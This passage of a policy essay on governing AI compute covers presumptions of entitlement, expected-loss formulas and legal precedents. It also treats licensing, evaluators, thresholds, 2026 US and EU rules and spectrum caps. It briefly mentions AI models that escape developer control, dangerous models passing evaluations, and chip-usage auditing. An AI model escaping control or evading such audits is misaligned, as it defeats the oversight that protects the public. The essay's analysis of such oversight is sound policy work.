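Räikkä's presumption of equality applies only to someone who lacks the relevant information, cannot easily get it, is not to blame for lacking it, and cannot postpone the decision. A regulator who wants to take away powers an organisation already holds should meet the same conditions, even though Timmer's definitions omit most of them.

Räikkä (2019), in *Distribution and ignorance*, considers how much someone may know and still count as ignorant. In his example, a woman owes two paintings to two builders, A and B, and wants to divide them by how well each one worked. She did not see the work, and although witnesses tell her that A did everything, she cannot check this in time. Räikkä stipulates an 85 percent chance that A deserves both paintings, a 10 percent chance that each builder deserves one, and a 5 percent chance that B deserves both. He thinks she may give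 both to A. Doing so would give an average of 0.2 paintings to the wrong builder, compared with 0.9 if she gave one to each, which supports his view. She cannot prove that A deserves both, but she knows too much to rely on a presumption.

A regulator is in a similar position with much of what AI companies hold. It can be fairly confident that they paid the market price for their chips, and it knows that developers used many books without permission, but it is much less sure which principle of justice is correct. Räikkä accepts that the presumption can apply when several plausible criteria conflict. He adds that people often use all the criteria at once in such cases, and then they don't need a presumption.

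A government can often satisfy several grounds for controlling compute at once, because they support claims to different powers. It can leave a company its chips and income because the company paid for them, and also let an outside body stop dangerous computations. It needs a presumption only when two grounds conflict over the same power. For example, a company may cite its ownership of the chips as a reason to turn a customer away, while the customer cites her need for a service she cannot get elsewhere.

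It is harder to say whether the regulator can postpone its decision. The philosopher D. E. Browne, whom Räikkä discusses, thinks that people who know too little should not presume anything. Räikkä replies with the example of a walker who has no evidence that an old bridge is weak but takes a longer path because a mistake could be serious. A regulator that presumes nothing about Google's chips leaves them with Google, so waiting favours the present holder. If a company has ordered chips but not yet received them, the regulator could suspend the purchase for a few weeks and investigate, which would reduce its need for a presumption.

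Much of the missing information is easy to get. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable, meaning that outsiders can find it, keep people from using it and measure it. A government could require companies to report how many chips they own or rent, on what terms, with what public support, and who decides what runs on them. Timmer's concern for individual privacy hardly applies here. Companies can object only that reporting would reveal trade secrets, and they could report those in confidence. Checking what the chips are computing is a harder technical problem.

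If a company could report the missing facts, the presumption supports a limit only until officials have received and read the report. A government could, for instance, bar any developer above the limit from adding capacity until it reports its chips, leases and safety tests. Officials would then have ninety days to decide, and the limit would lapse if they missed the deadline, so they could not prolong it by delaying their review. If the company refused to report, the limit would stay in place, because the company would then be the reason officials lacked the facts.

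Disclosure laws cannot reveal how land and minerals changed hands centuries ago, or whether Nozick's theory is correct. This kind of ignorance would give no reason to single out data centres, and a limit based on it might last indefinitely.

Governments are also partly to blame for what they do not know, because they could have created a register of AI chips and have not. On a strict reading of Räikkä, they are therefore not entitled to rely on the presumption. That would leave citizens unprotected because their officials had been slow. It seems better to let a government at fault impose a limit, provided that it passes a disclosure law at the same time.

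Finally, Räikkä assumes that an equal division is possible. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about one for every 400 people. An equal share would therefore be about a four-hundredth of a chip, which is too little to train a frontier model. In this respect, a limit on holdings suits compute better than the presumption of equality does, because it leaves holdings that are large enough to use.

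### The cost of each mistake

A regulator that meets all these conditions still needs a reason to choose a limit over no limit. Räikkä quotes the legal scholar Peter Westen, who thinks the choice between two opposite presumptions should depend on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do.

To apply this to compute, let p be the probability that the holder is entitled to what it controls. A is the loss if the regulator permits a holding to which the holder is not entitled, and B is the loss if it limits one to which the holder is entitled. Permitting is a mistake only if the holder is not entitled, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × A. Limiting is a mistake only if the holder is entitled, so its expected loss is p × B. Limiting has the lower expected loss when

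p × B < (1 − p) × A

Adding p × A to both sides gives p × (A + B) < A, and therefore

p < A / (A + B)

The numbers in the table are purely illustrative.

| p | A | B | Expected loss if permitted | Expected loss if limited | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Limit |
| 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 | Permit |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Permit |

In the first row, the holder is probably entitled, but the regulator should still impose a limit because wrongly permitting the holding would do three times as much harm as wrongly limiting it. If the two losses were reversed, the regulator should permit the holding, even though it would know no more about the holder. A regulator with no idea whether the holder is entitled might set p at 0.5. The choice would then depend on whether A is larger than B, so ignorance alone does not settle which default is right.

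The same formula makes a standard of proof easier to interpret. If a government lifted the limit only when it was 95 percent sure that the holder was entitled, it would treat a wrongly permitted holding as 19 times as bad as a wrongly imposed limit. Any figure Timmer chose for decisive evidence would imply a ratio of this kind.

The formula also gives the value of disclosure. In the first row, the regulator expects to lose 0.6 even if it makes the better choice. A report that settled the question would remove that loss, so it is worth demanding if the burden of producing it is less than 0.6.

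People's estimates of A and B differ enormously. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, supports a law against owning more than about eight H100 chips without monitoring. If this limit is too low, it will stop a few people from pursuing interesting projects, though nine of the chips would cost them at least $270,000 anyway. If it is too high, the expected result, according to the website, is that everyone dies. On these premises, almost no evidence of entitlement would be strong enough to justify letting someone have a ninth chip.

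But this argument has little to do with entitlement. Someone who bought nine chips with honest earnings could be just as dangerous as someone who stole them. The formula needs another term, D, for the harm that a limit would prevent whether or not the holder is entitled. Permitting the holding now has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A + D, so limiting is better when

p < (A + D) / (A + B)

With A = 1 and B = 3, as in the second row, adding a D of 2 raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. The regulator should then limit the holding, because p is still 0.6. If D is larger than B, the regulator should limit the holding even when it is certain that the holder is entitled. Danger can therefore justify a limit without any presumption about entitlement, but anyone who relies on this argument has to show that the danger is real and that the limit would reduce it.

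The Montana Legislature chose the opposite default in its *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which finds that the state's constitutional rights to property and free expression include a right to own and use computational resources. A government that restricts private ownership or lawful use of these resources must show that the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. In the formula's terms, the legislature treats B as large. This is plausible for a citizen who would lose her home computer, but much less so for a company with millions of chips.

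B also depends on which power the regulator limits. Requiring OpenAI to give reasons when it closes an account would do little harm, even if OpenAI had the right to close the account without explanation. Requiring Google to sell a third of its data centres might interrupt services that many businesses rely on. The same doubt about entitlement can therefore justify the first measure but not the second.

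### Presumptions in the law

When courts cannot be certain who owns a piece of property, they have long treated possession as evidence of title. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The court held that finding the jewel gave the boy a better right to it than anyone except its true owner, and the goldsmith had to pay him.

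This presumption favors whoever has physical control, unless a challenger proves a better title. Proving only that the possessor is not the owner is not enough. For OpenAI's rented machines, the presumption would protect Oracle, which has them in its buildings, and OpenAI would have whatever rights its contract gives it.

Britain's unexplained wealth orders, created by the Criminal Finances Act 2017, put the burden on the holder instead. A court can order someone to explain how they obtained property worth more than £50,000 if their known lawful income seems too low to have paid for it. The person must also be a senior official from outside the European Economic Area, a relative or associate of one, or someone with suspected links to serious crime. In 2022 Parliament widened the grounds, for example to reach people who manage property for its real owner. If the person fails to respond without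 a reasonable excuse, the court presumes that the state may recover the property as the proceeds of unlawful conduct. If they do respond, the presumption does not arise, and the authorities have to prove their case in the usual way.

The authorities have rarely used these orders. The Home Office expected about twenty cases a year, but in the first four years the National Crime Agency obtained orders in only four cases. In one, a Leeds businessman whom the agency suspected of laundering money gave up property worth about £10 million. In another, the High Court cancelled orders over London homes worth about £80 million that belonged to relatives of Kazakhstan's former president. The owners had given evidence about where the money came from, and the agency faced a legal bill of about £1.5 million. Parliament later reduced the legal costs the authorities could face, but the Serious Fraud Office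 did not obtain its first order until January 2025.

A similar order would probably do little to take chips from a large AI company, because the company would respond with invoices for them. The order might still be useful for obtaining those invoices. As with the temporary limit described above, the holder loses the benefit of the doubt only by refusing to answer.

The American presumption against certain mergers depends on market share and concentration, not on how a company acquired its property. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a merger that would have given one bank at least 30 percent of its local market. It held that a merger is presumptively unlawful if it produces a very large share and significantly increases concentration. The government's 2023 Merger Guidelines set the thresholds at a combined share above 30 percent and an increase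 of more than 100 points in a concentration index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence that the shares are misleading, for instance because new competitors could easily enter the market.

If AI compute counted as a market for this purpose, a merger between Google, with 25 percent, and Meta, with 10 percent, would trigger the presumption. The combined share would be 35 percent, and the index would rise by 2 × 25 × 10 = 500 points. If Google instead reached 35 percent by buying more chips from Nvidia, the presumption would not apply, because it covers mergers and not a company's own growth.

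In all these examples, a known fact triggers the presumption and makes its conclusion more likely. People who possess things usually own them, and officials on modest salaries who buy mansions have usually obtained the money dishonestly. A large stock of chips is poor evidence that a company acquired them wrongfully, since most companies buy them openly from the manufacturer. It is better evidence of the company's power over its customers and rivals.

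A workable legal presumption for compute would therefore most resemble the merger rule, but it would have to cover growth as well as mergers. Control over a large share of frontier capacity would trigger it. The company could rebut it by showing that its customers can easily switch to another provider, or that an independent body already reviews its decisions about customers.

### Who would receive the capacity

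A company's failure to rebut the presumption would not by itself entitle the state to its chips. Showing that Google has no claim to its data centres would not give a government one, just as the boy's lack of ownership did not entitle the goldsmith to keep the jewel. When a company has wronged identifiable people, they are the obvious ones to receive what it gives up, as authors did in the Bartz settlement. But if the objection is that the company has more power than anyone should have, there is no victim to whom the government could return that power.

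The state may well exceed the same limit. If the US government took over the compute of the five hyperscalers, it would hold 71 percent of the world total, nearly three times Google's present share, so any percentage limit that applied to Google would apply to the government too.

Supporters of state ownership can reply that the limit is meant for private parties, and that an elected government answers to its citizens. Timmer's definition refers to the wealth of people, not states. However, the limit was extended to companies because of their control over others, which governments also have. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that centralising AI to keep it from terrorists could be an overcorrection that leads to an entrenched totalitarian regime. Effective courts and a strong parliament might be a good reason to allow a state more capacity than a company, but the state should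 have to show that it has them, just as a company has to show that its customers can leave.

The formula can account for this by adding a term, R, for the expected loss from the new holder's control. A transfer is then better than leaving the capacity where it is only if p × B + R is less than (1 − p) × A. If p = 0.6, A = 3 and B = 1, then 0.6 + R must be less than 1.2, so R must be below 0.6. A regulator that considered only the company's faults would miss this condition and might replace a bad holder with a worse one.

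*Dispersal* avoids the problem by dividing the excess among many holders, much as some regulators cap how much radio spectrum one mobile operator may hold. The buyers would not need a special claim to the chips, because none of them would control enough to dominate anyone. If the limit were 10 percent of world compute, Google would have to sell about 15 percent of world compute, and Meta could buy hardly any of it because it is already near the limit. Google could keep the proceeds, since the objection was to its power, not its purchases.

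Bennett and Claassen argue that a society can accept powerful firms, break them up or make them more accountable, but that accepting them leaves power unbalanced and breaking them up sacrifices economies of scale. Dispersing frontier AI computing capacity would also increase the number of organisations that could cause a serious accident. Dispersing only ownership would accomplish little, because OpenAI could rent from all the new owners and control as much capacity as before.

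Making firms accountable raises what economists call agency costs, the inefficiencies of having some people act on behalf of others. Bennett and Claassen count state ownership as a form of accountability, with the managers as agents of the state and the state answerable to the public. Agency costs grow as the people in charge become more varied. Firms may also find ways around the rules. The British retailer John Lewis belongs to its workers and gives them generous benefits, but its cleaners work for outside contractors and get none of these. An AI company required to share decisions with the public might similarly move its most sensitive work to a supplier.

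Under *trusteeship*, someone would run the capacity for the benefit of others. A trustee need not be entitled to the property, just as an administrator can run a bankrupt company without owning it. Claassen and Robeyns describe Danish companies such as Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, in which a foundation holds most of the control rights and its charter states the company's purpose. They would let a founder's family sit on the foundation's board, which would be a poor arrangement if the family's control was the original problem.

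The trustee would still control the machines, and might have wide discretion in running them. If the beneficiaries were all users of frontier AI, or all citizens, they would want many incompatible things, and the trustee would have to choose among them. Trusteeship is therefore better as a temporary measure. While the regulator investigates, a court could appoint a trustee to keep existing services running and forbid the trustee to start large new projects. The income could go elsewhere in the meantime. Claassen and Robeyns suggest a public fund that pays dividends to all citizens, and such a fund would not need any control over the data centres.

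*Non-use* requires no recipient, because everyone has to leave the excess capacity idle. This makes sense if the capacity is too dangerous in anybody's hands, which is roughly what *If Anyone Builds It* argues about large AI projects. Otherwise it is wasteful, since customers lose a service and the chips lose value as faster ones appear. Non-use also leaves some of the domination in place. An owner who can switch a data centre back on still has power over others, and if the government posts guards to prevent this, whoever commands the guards gains that power instead. A ban on training runs above a certain size would do less damage, because companies could still use their chips to serve customers.

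The question of who should receive a power is hardest for ownership, because chips that one party gives up must go to another or stand idle. A legislature could abolish other powers, such as OpenAI's power to turn away a security researcher without giving reasons, and nobody else would acquire them. A tribunal that heard the researcher's appeal would gain the power to review OpenAI's decision, but it would not have to run a data centre.

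## Licences to train, host and deploy

Licensing frontier AI would restrict how it is used without changing who owns it, just as a pharmacist owns the morphine in her safe but may not sell it without a licence. Google would keep its data centres and Anthropic would keep Claude, but each would need permission before it trained a very large model, rented out a large amount of compute or released a finished system. The regulator would gain only the power to stop these uses.

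The ground for licensing is danger to third parties, so the regulator has to judge how dangerous a planned use is. When the danger is uncertain, a licence requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that the use is safe enough before going ahead. Without that requirement, the developer may proceed until the government shows that there is a danger. Most American proposals to let the government "block" dangerous models leave the burden on the government and give it a faster way to intervene, so they are not licences in the strict sense.

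### From application to withdrawal

In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (2023), Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues asked the British government to consider requiring companies to report very large training runs and, perhaps later, to apply for a licence. Haydn Belfield set out a fuller sequence of steps in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about five times the size of GPT-4's. It would notify the government and then submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builder of a nuclear power plant does. The argument would include the capabilities the developer expects, its plans for testing and its protection against theft. At first, outside assessors would comment on the argument. Later, a regulator would have to approve the run before it started, as regulators already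 do for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

The owner of the data centre would also have to send auditors regular, anonymised usage reports, which they could check by sending a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run or with serving customers. The check shows only whether the chip is in use, so auditors would need other records to tell which. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such proposals depend on methods for metering chips and proving what they computed, and these methods are not yet reliable enough for regulators.

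At the next stage, which Belfield calls a release gate, independent testers examine the finished model. The regulator then either authorises its release or asks for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also suggests testing during training, to find threats earlier. The Hugging Face incident supports this suggestion, because it happened during internal tests, before a release gate would have applied. A condition on a licence to train or host could have required OpenAI to run its monitoring system on those tests.

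If a developer skipped these steps, the regulator would halt the run and might penalise both the developer and the data centre. Belfield would also let only companies that accept oversight accumulate the chips needed for a frontier run. This would be an effective threat while chips are scarce, but it goes further than withdrawing a licence, because a company that lost its permission would also be unable to buy chips. The rule would therefore limit the chips a company can hold as well as how it uses them.

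### Whether evaluators are good enough

Licensing can fail at any of these stages if evaluators cannot recognise a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, states that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet. It proposes that developers engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them, give it access to their unredacted risk reports and most capable models, and let it publish its disagreements. Developers might look for the most lenient evaluator, so the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to high-stakes cases.

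Weak tests can still be useful. Suppose 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but also fails 9 of the 90 safe ones. Of the 83 models that pass, 2 are dangerous, or about 2.4 percent, compared with 10 percent before testing. However, more than half of the 17 rejected models are safe. Nobody knows the real error rates, and they may get worse. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), that more powerful models are harder to oversee. Because dangerous models can pass the tests, a licence should not protect a developer from being sued. Anthropic agrees that compliance should bring no immunity.

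An evaluator who finds a danger also needs someone who can act on it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators today can inspect systems and issue warnings but cannot stop anything. They want a named person to answer for every consequential decision, and an outside supervisor to have the authority to stop a system. They would count that authority as real only if someone had used it or tested it under independent observation. This requirement is sensible because a regulator that first tries to shut down a data centre during an emergency may not know whom to contact.

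Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each system takes to build and to check. The UK's AI Security Institute published its cyber results on GPT-6.2 Astra only after customers had begun using the model. Under a licence, the company would have had to wait for such results before releasing it, so a slow evaluator would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish their arrangements, and leave contracts and laws for later. That makes it easy to begin, but publishing the name of a company's decision-maker doesn't give any outsider the power to overrule that person.

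### Four triggers

A licensing law must specify who needs a licence. Legislators have mostly relied on the number of operations in a training run, which a developer can estimate in advance, but dangerous abilities may appear only once the model exists. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans for models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. An amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million because critics expected more models to exceed the threshold as computing became cheaper.

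Researchers have not found an amount of training compute at which models become dangerous, and proposed thresholds vary widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give a figure. Two would prohibit any training run as large as GPT-4's, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The other two would allow such a run under a licence or monitoring, and prohibit only runs above 10^27 FLOP.

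Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that newer models often do better when given more time to work on a request, which uses compute after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing regimes that have training thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on this later compute. It also cites research by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer can stay under a threshold, for instance by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

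Even counting the computation used to train a model is difficult. Legislators have to decide whether to include work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and whether to include the computation one model uses to write training text for another. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could answer such questions, but expect different states to answer them differently and developers to exploit the differences.

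A law could instead require a licence for any model with a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. This comes closest to what regulators care about, but it would also give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities, since finding one could mean they need a licence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier by general performance, as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. That definition keeps up with progress, but an old model could drop out of it because other models improved, even though the old model is no safer than before.

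Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply regulation to developers above a certain size. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare developers to banks, which need continuous supervision because a failure in their procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely changes like this after it leaves the factory. Supervising the whole company would also cover risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as a disloyal employee or a badly guarded technical secret. A developer might split itself into several companies to stay below $1 billion, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and with so few firms at the frontier, such a split would be obvious.

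The duty can also fall on cloud companies that rent out the machines. Whittlestone and colleagues compare this to a bank's duty to know its customers. A cloud company would find out who is behind a very large order and might check the name against a blacklist. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for reports on large foreign customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries. Customer checks help identify hidden buyers, but they don't show what the customer is computing. They also don't cover Google when it trains on its own chips.

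OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024, shows how much depends on the choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a figure of about 100 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, from research by Microsoft, though they warn that it may be wrong. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. With 15 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for the time, that gives

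6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimated computing power used to train o1-mini is less than a tenth of California's threshold. The estimate leaves out the additional training that taught the model to reason, but that training would have had to use ten times as much computing power as everything else to bring the total above the threshold. Yet o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

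| Trigger | Rule applied | Would it cover o1-mini? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | Almost certainly not |
| Capability | Coding ability above that of many frontier models | Yes |
| Size of developer | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Yes, through OpenAI |
| Customer identification | Large foreign customers of American clouds | No, because OpenAI is American |

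If the last rule applied to American customers too, Microsoft would have reported OpenAI as a very large customer without mentioning o1-mini. Developer size therefore seems the best way to decide whom to supervise, with capability tests to decide which of their releases need permission. Compute thresholds and customer checks would still help to find a large developer that nobody had heard of.

### Newcomers and incumbents

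Licences can protect established companies from competition. OpenAI can afford a department that writes safety cases, but a company with thirty employees may not. Ball and Ramakrishnan set their threshold at $1 billion partly for this reason. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. A startup that built a very dangerous model for $50 million would escape both rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier.

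Incumbents may also shape the rules to suit themselves. A commentary from Fudan University argues that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents his company's early compliance to investors as an advantage. A company that already tests its models for the risks named in a law spends little extra to comply, while its rivals spend more. This is a reason to check which company's existing practices a proposed rule resembles. A resemblance does not show that the rule is bad, however, because a careful company would also recommend what it already does.

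Both objections apply much more strongly to Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's proposed charter, which is the closest thing to a full licence in current American politics. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need approval from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The proposal has no lower size limit and does not define "AI company", so it might cover a firm with three employees. Charter fees would pay for the new authority, which would make it financially dependent on the companies it supervises. If Congress voted on individual large companies, they would also have a reason to lobby for their own approval and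 against a competitor's. The proposal is a framework, and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the model. The Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold. It has been able to enforce the developer's duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

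Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, much as a licensing body can revoke a licence, but a developer does not need the Commission's permission before releasing a model in Europe. The Act is also weaker for models used inside the company than for those on the market. *Beyond Training* notes that the Act's exceptions for internal deployment make enforcement harder.

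American states have mostly required disclosure. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which passed in early 2026, as transparency laws. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). These disclosures give a regulator much of the information in a licence application, but a developer may release its model without waiting for approval.

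At federal level, President Trump signed the White House Accord in September 2026 with six chief executives: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI, Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary and mainly about internal and external safety audits. A company could therefore ignore its auditors without breaking the law, although it would be breaking its commitment to the president.

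The federal government has restricted AI models even without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The suspension lasted nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict a model.

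Earlier that month Trump had signed an executive order that lets developers show powerful models to the government before release but does not require it. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* gives the period as up to 30 days. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the order also creates a classified process for deciding which models it covers. Developers therefore cannot read the criteria in advance, and citizens cannot check whether officials apply them equally. A published licensing standard would restrain the government as well as the companies.

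### When a government may block a release

In the same month, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He would require technical tests and audits for frontier models, as for aircraft, and have the government block or reverse the release of any model that fails high safety standards. A public agency or government-authorised private bodies could do the testing.

Anthropic offered legislators several options for enforcement. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence, or had too little time or access, or if the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrected the fault or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court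 and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. That last restriction would protect developers from political favouritism, but the agency would be unable to act if a qualified evaluator wrongly declared a dangerous model safe.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Anthropic's June proposal had also listed automated AI research that could accelerate such dangers. The Commerce Department would be the only federal agency that could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

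Much would depend on how likely the harm has to be. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage has an expected cost of $2 billion, but a judge might not regard such an unlikely event as imminent. A report of imminent risk might also come too late, because evaluators would have 72 hours to make it and the attack on Hugging Face might have been over by then. That attack also seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so the government would have had to persuade the judge that something much worse was about to happen.

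Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's leaked bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Their complaint is plausible, since the bill would rule out a direct order like the one Anthropic received in June. But that order is also the best argument for involving a judge. A fairer compromise would let an agency stop a model for a few days on published grounds, and require the agency to convince a court before the time ran out. Anthropic's June proposal included an option like this.

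The bill would also override some state laws. Yeni Şafak says this contradicts Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep their authority unless there is a strong federal law. The company has changed its position only if its own bill doesn't count as strong. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

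Senate negotiators had drafted another bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In November Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to displace only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

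Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, so with full attendance about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

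### Free speech and open models

Courts might not let Congress require a full licence. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the US government to require permission before someone publishes, and developers could argue that releasing a model is publishing. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument from a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts settled the question.

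If courts treated a release as speech, they might apply *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case in which the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go promptly to a judge and bear the burden of proof. Anthropic's court procedure would fit these conditions fairly well, but a release licence would fit them badly if it made the developer prove its model safe. Licences to train or host would be easier to defend, since a company that runs a computation in its own data centre is not publishing anything.

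Those earlier licences matter most for models that developers release openly, for anyone to download and run. OpenAI can cut off access to a model it runs on rented machines, but after a developer withdraws an open model, everyone who has already downloaded it still has a copy and can modify it. A regulator could order cloud companies not to host the model, but people may be able to run a small model on their own equipment. The regulator would therefore have to decide whether to allow a release before the first download, and should ask what the model could do after someone had removed its safeguards.

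To control models already in circulation, a government would have to restrict who may possess or use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such restrictions would seriously threaten personal liberty, and doubt they would work without close cooperation between countries. They would rather spend heavily on making essential infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier AI itself. Fixing a hospital's software, for example, makes the hospital safer from every copy of a model, including copies that regulators cannot find.

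## Limits on size and duties to share access

A company with a licence could still own as many chips as it can afford and turn away customers it dislikes. Other rules would leave chips in private hands but limit how many one company may hold, or whom it may refuse. Most of these rules are meant to curb the power that large holders have over customers and rivals. Limits on the total amount of compute are meant to reduce danger, or the strain on electricity and water.

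### What a cap can count

A compute cap can limit each holder to a fixed amount, such as 3 million H100-equivalents, or to a share of the total, such as 15 percent. It can also limit the total itself. A fixed amount makes sense if the concern is what one company could do with its chips, because a dangerous training run needs the same number of operations however many chips other companies own. A share makes sense if the concern is how much power one company has, because customers depend less on a large company when they can turn to other large ones. A cap on the total slows the whole industry and leaves each holder's share roughly unchanged.

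Legislators also have to decide which total to measure a developer's share against. OpenAI used about 9 percent of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so a cap of 15 percent of world compute would not have affected it. If the cap had instead been 15 percent of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five leading developers used, OpenAI (28 percent), Google DeepMind (26 percent), Anthropic (19 percent) and Meta (16 percent) would all have exceeded it. The five could not have complied by trading chips among themselves, because together they could hold at most 75 percent of the total, and newcomers would have had to take the rest.

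### The American spectrum cap

The best-known precedent for capping how much one company can hold comes from mobile telephony. Operators need radio spectrum, which the US government licenses in bands measured in megahertz (MHz). In 1994 most Americans could choose between only two cellular companies, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was about to issue new licences. It feared that a few operators would acquire most of the spectrum and then raise prices or hold back capacity, so it barred any operator from holding more than 45 MHz in one area (FCC, *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review*, 2002). The cap applied to about 180 MHz in each area, which left room for at least four operators.

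Different kinds of licence covered different territories, so when the FCC measured an operator's spectrum holdings, it counted a newer licence together with an older one only if at least 10 percent of the people in the newer licence's area lived inside the older one's. It also counted spectrum that the operator held through other companies. In 1999 it let passive institutional investors own up to 40 percent of an operator without the operator's spectrum counting as theirs. That year it also raised the cap to 55 MHz in rural areas, which had too few customers to support many networks.

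By the end of 2000, 91 percent of Americans lived in a county with at least three operators, and 75 percent in one with at least five. Mobile prices fell by 12.3 percent that year while overall consumer prices rose. In November 2001 the FCC (2001) announced that it would raise the cap to 55 MHz everywhere and abolish it from 1 January 2003. Nobel (2001), in *FCC Loosens Spectrum Cap*, reports that the vote was three to one and that Verizon Wireless, AT&T Wireless and VoiceStream, which were at the 45 MHz limit in several markets, all welcomed the decision.

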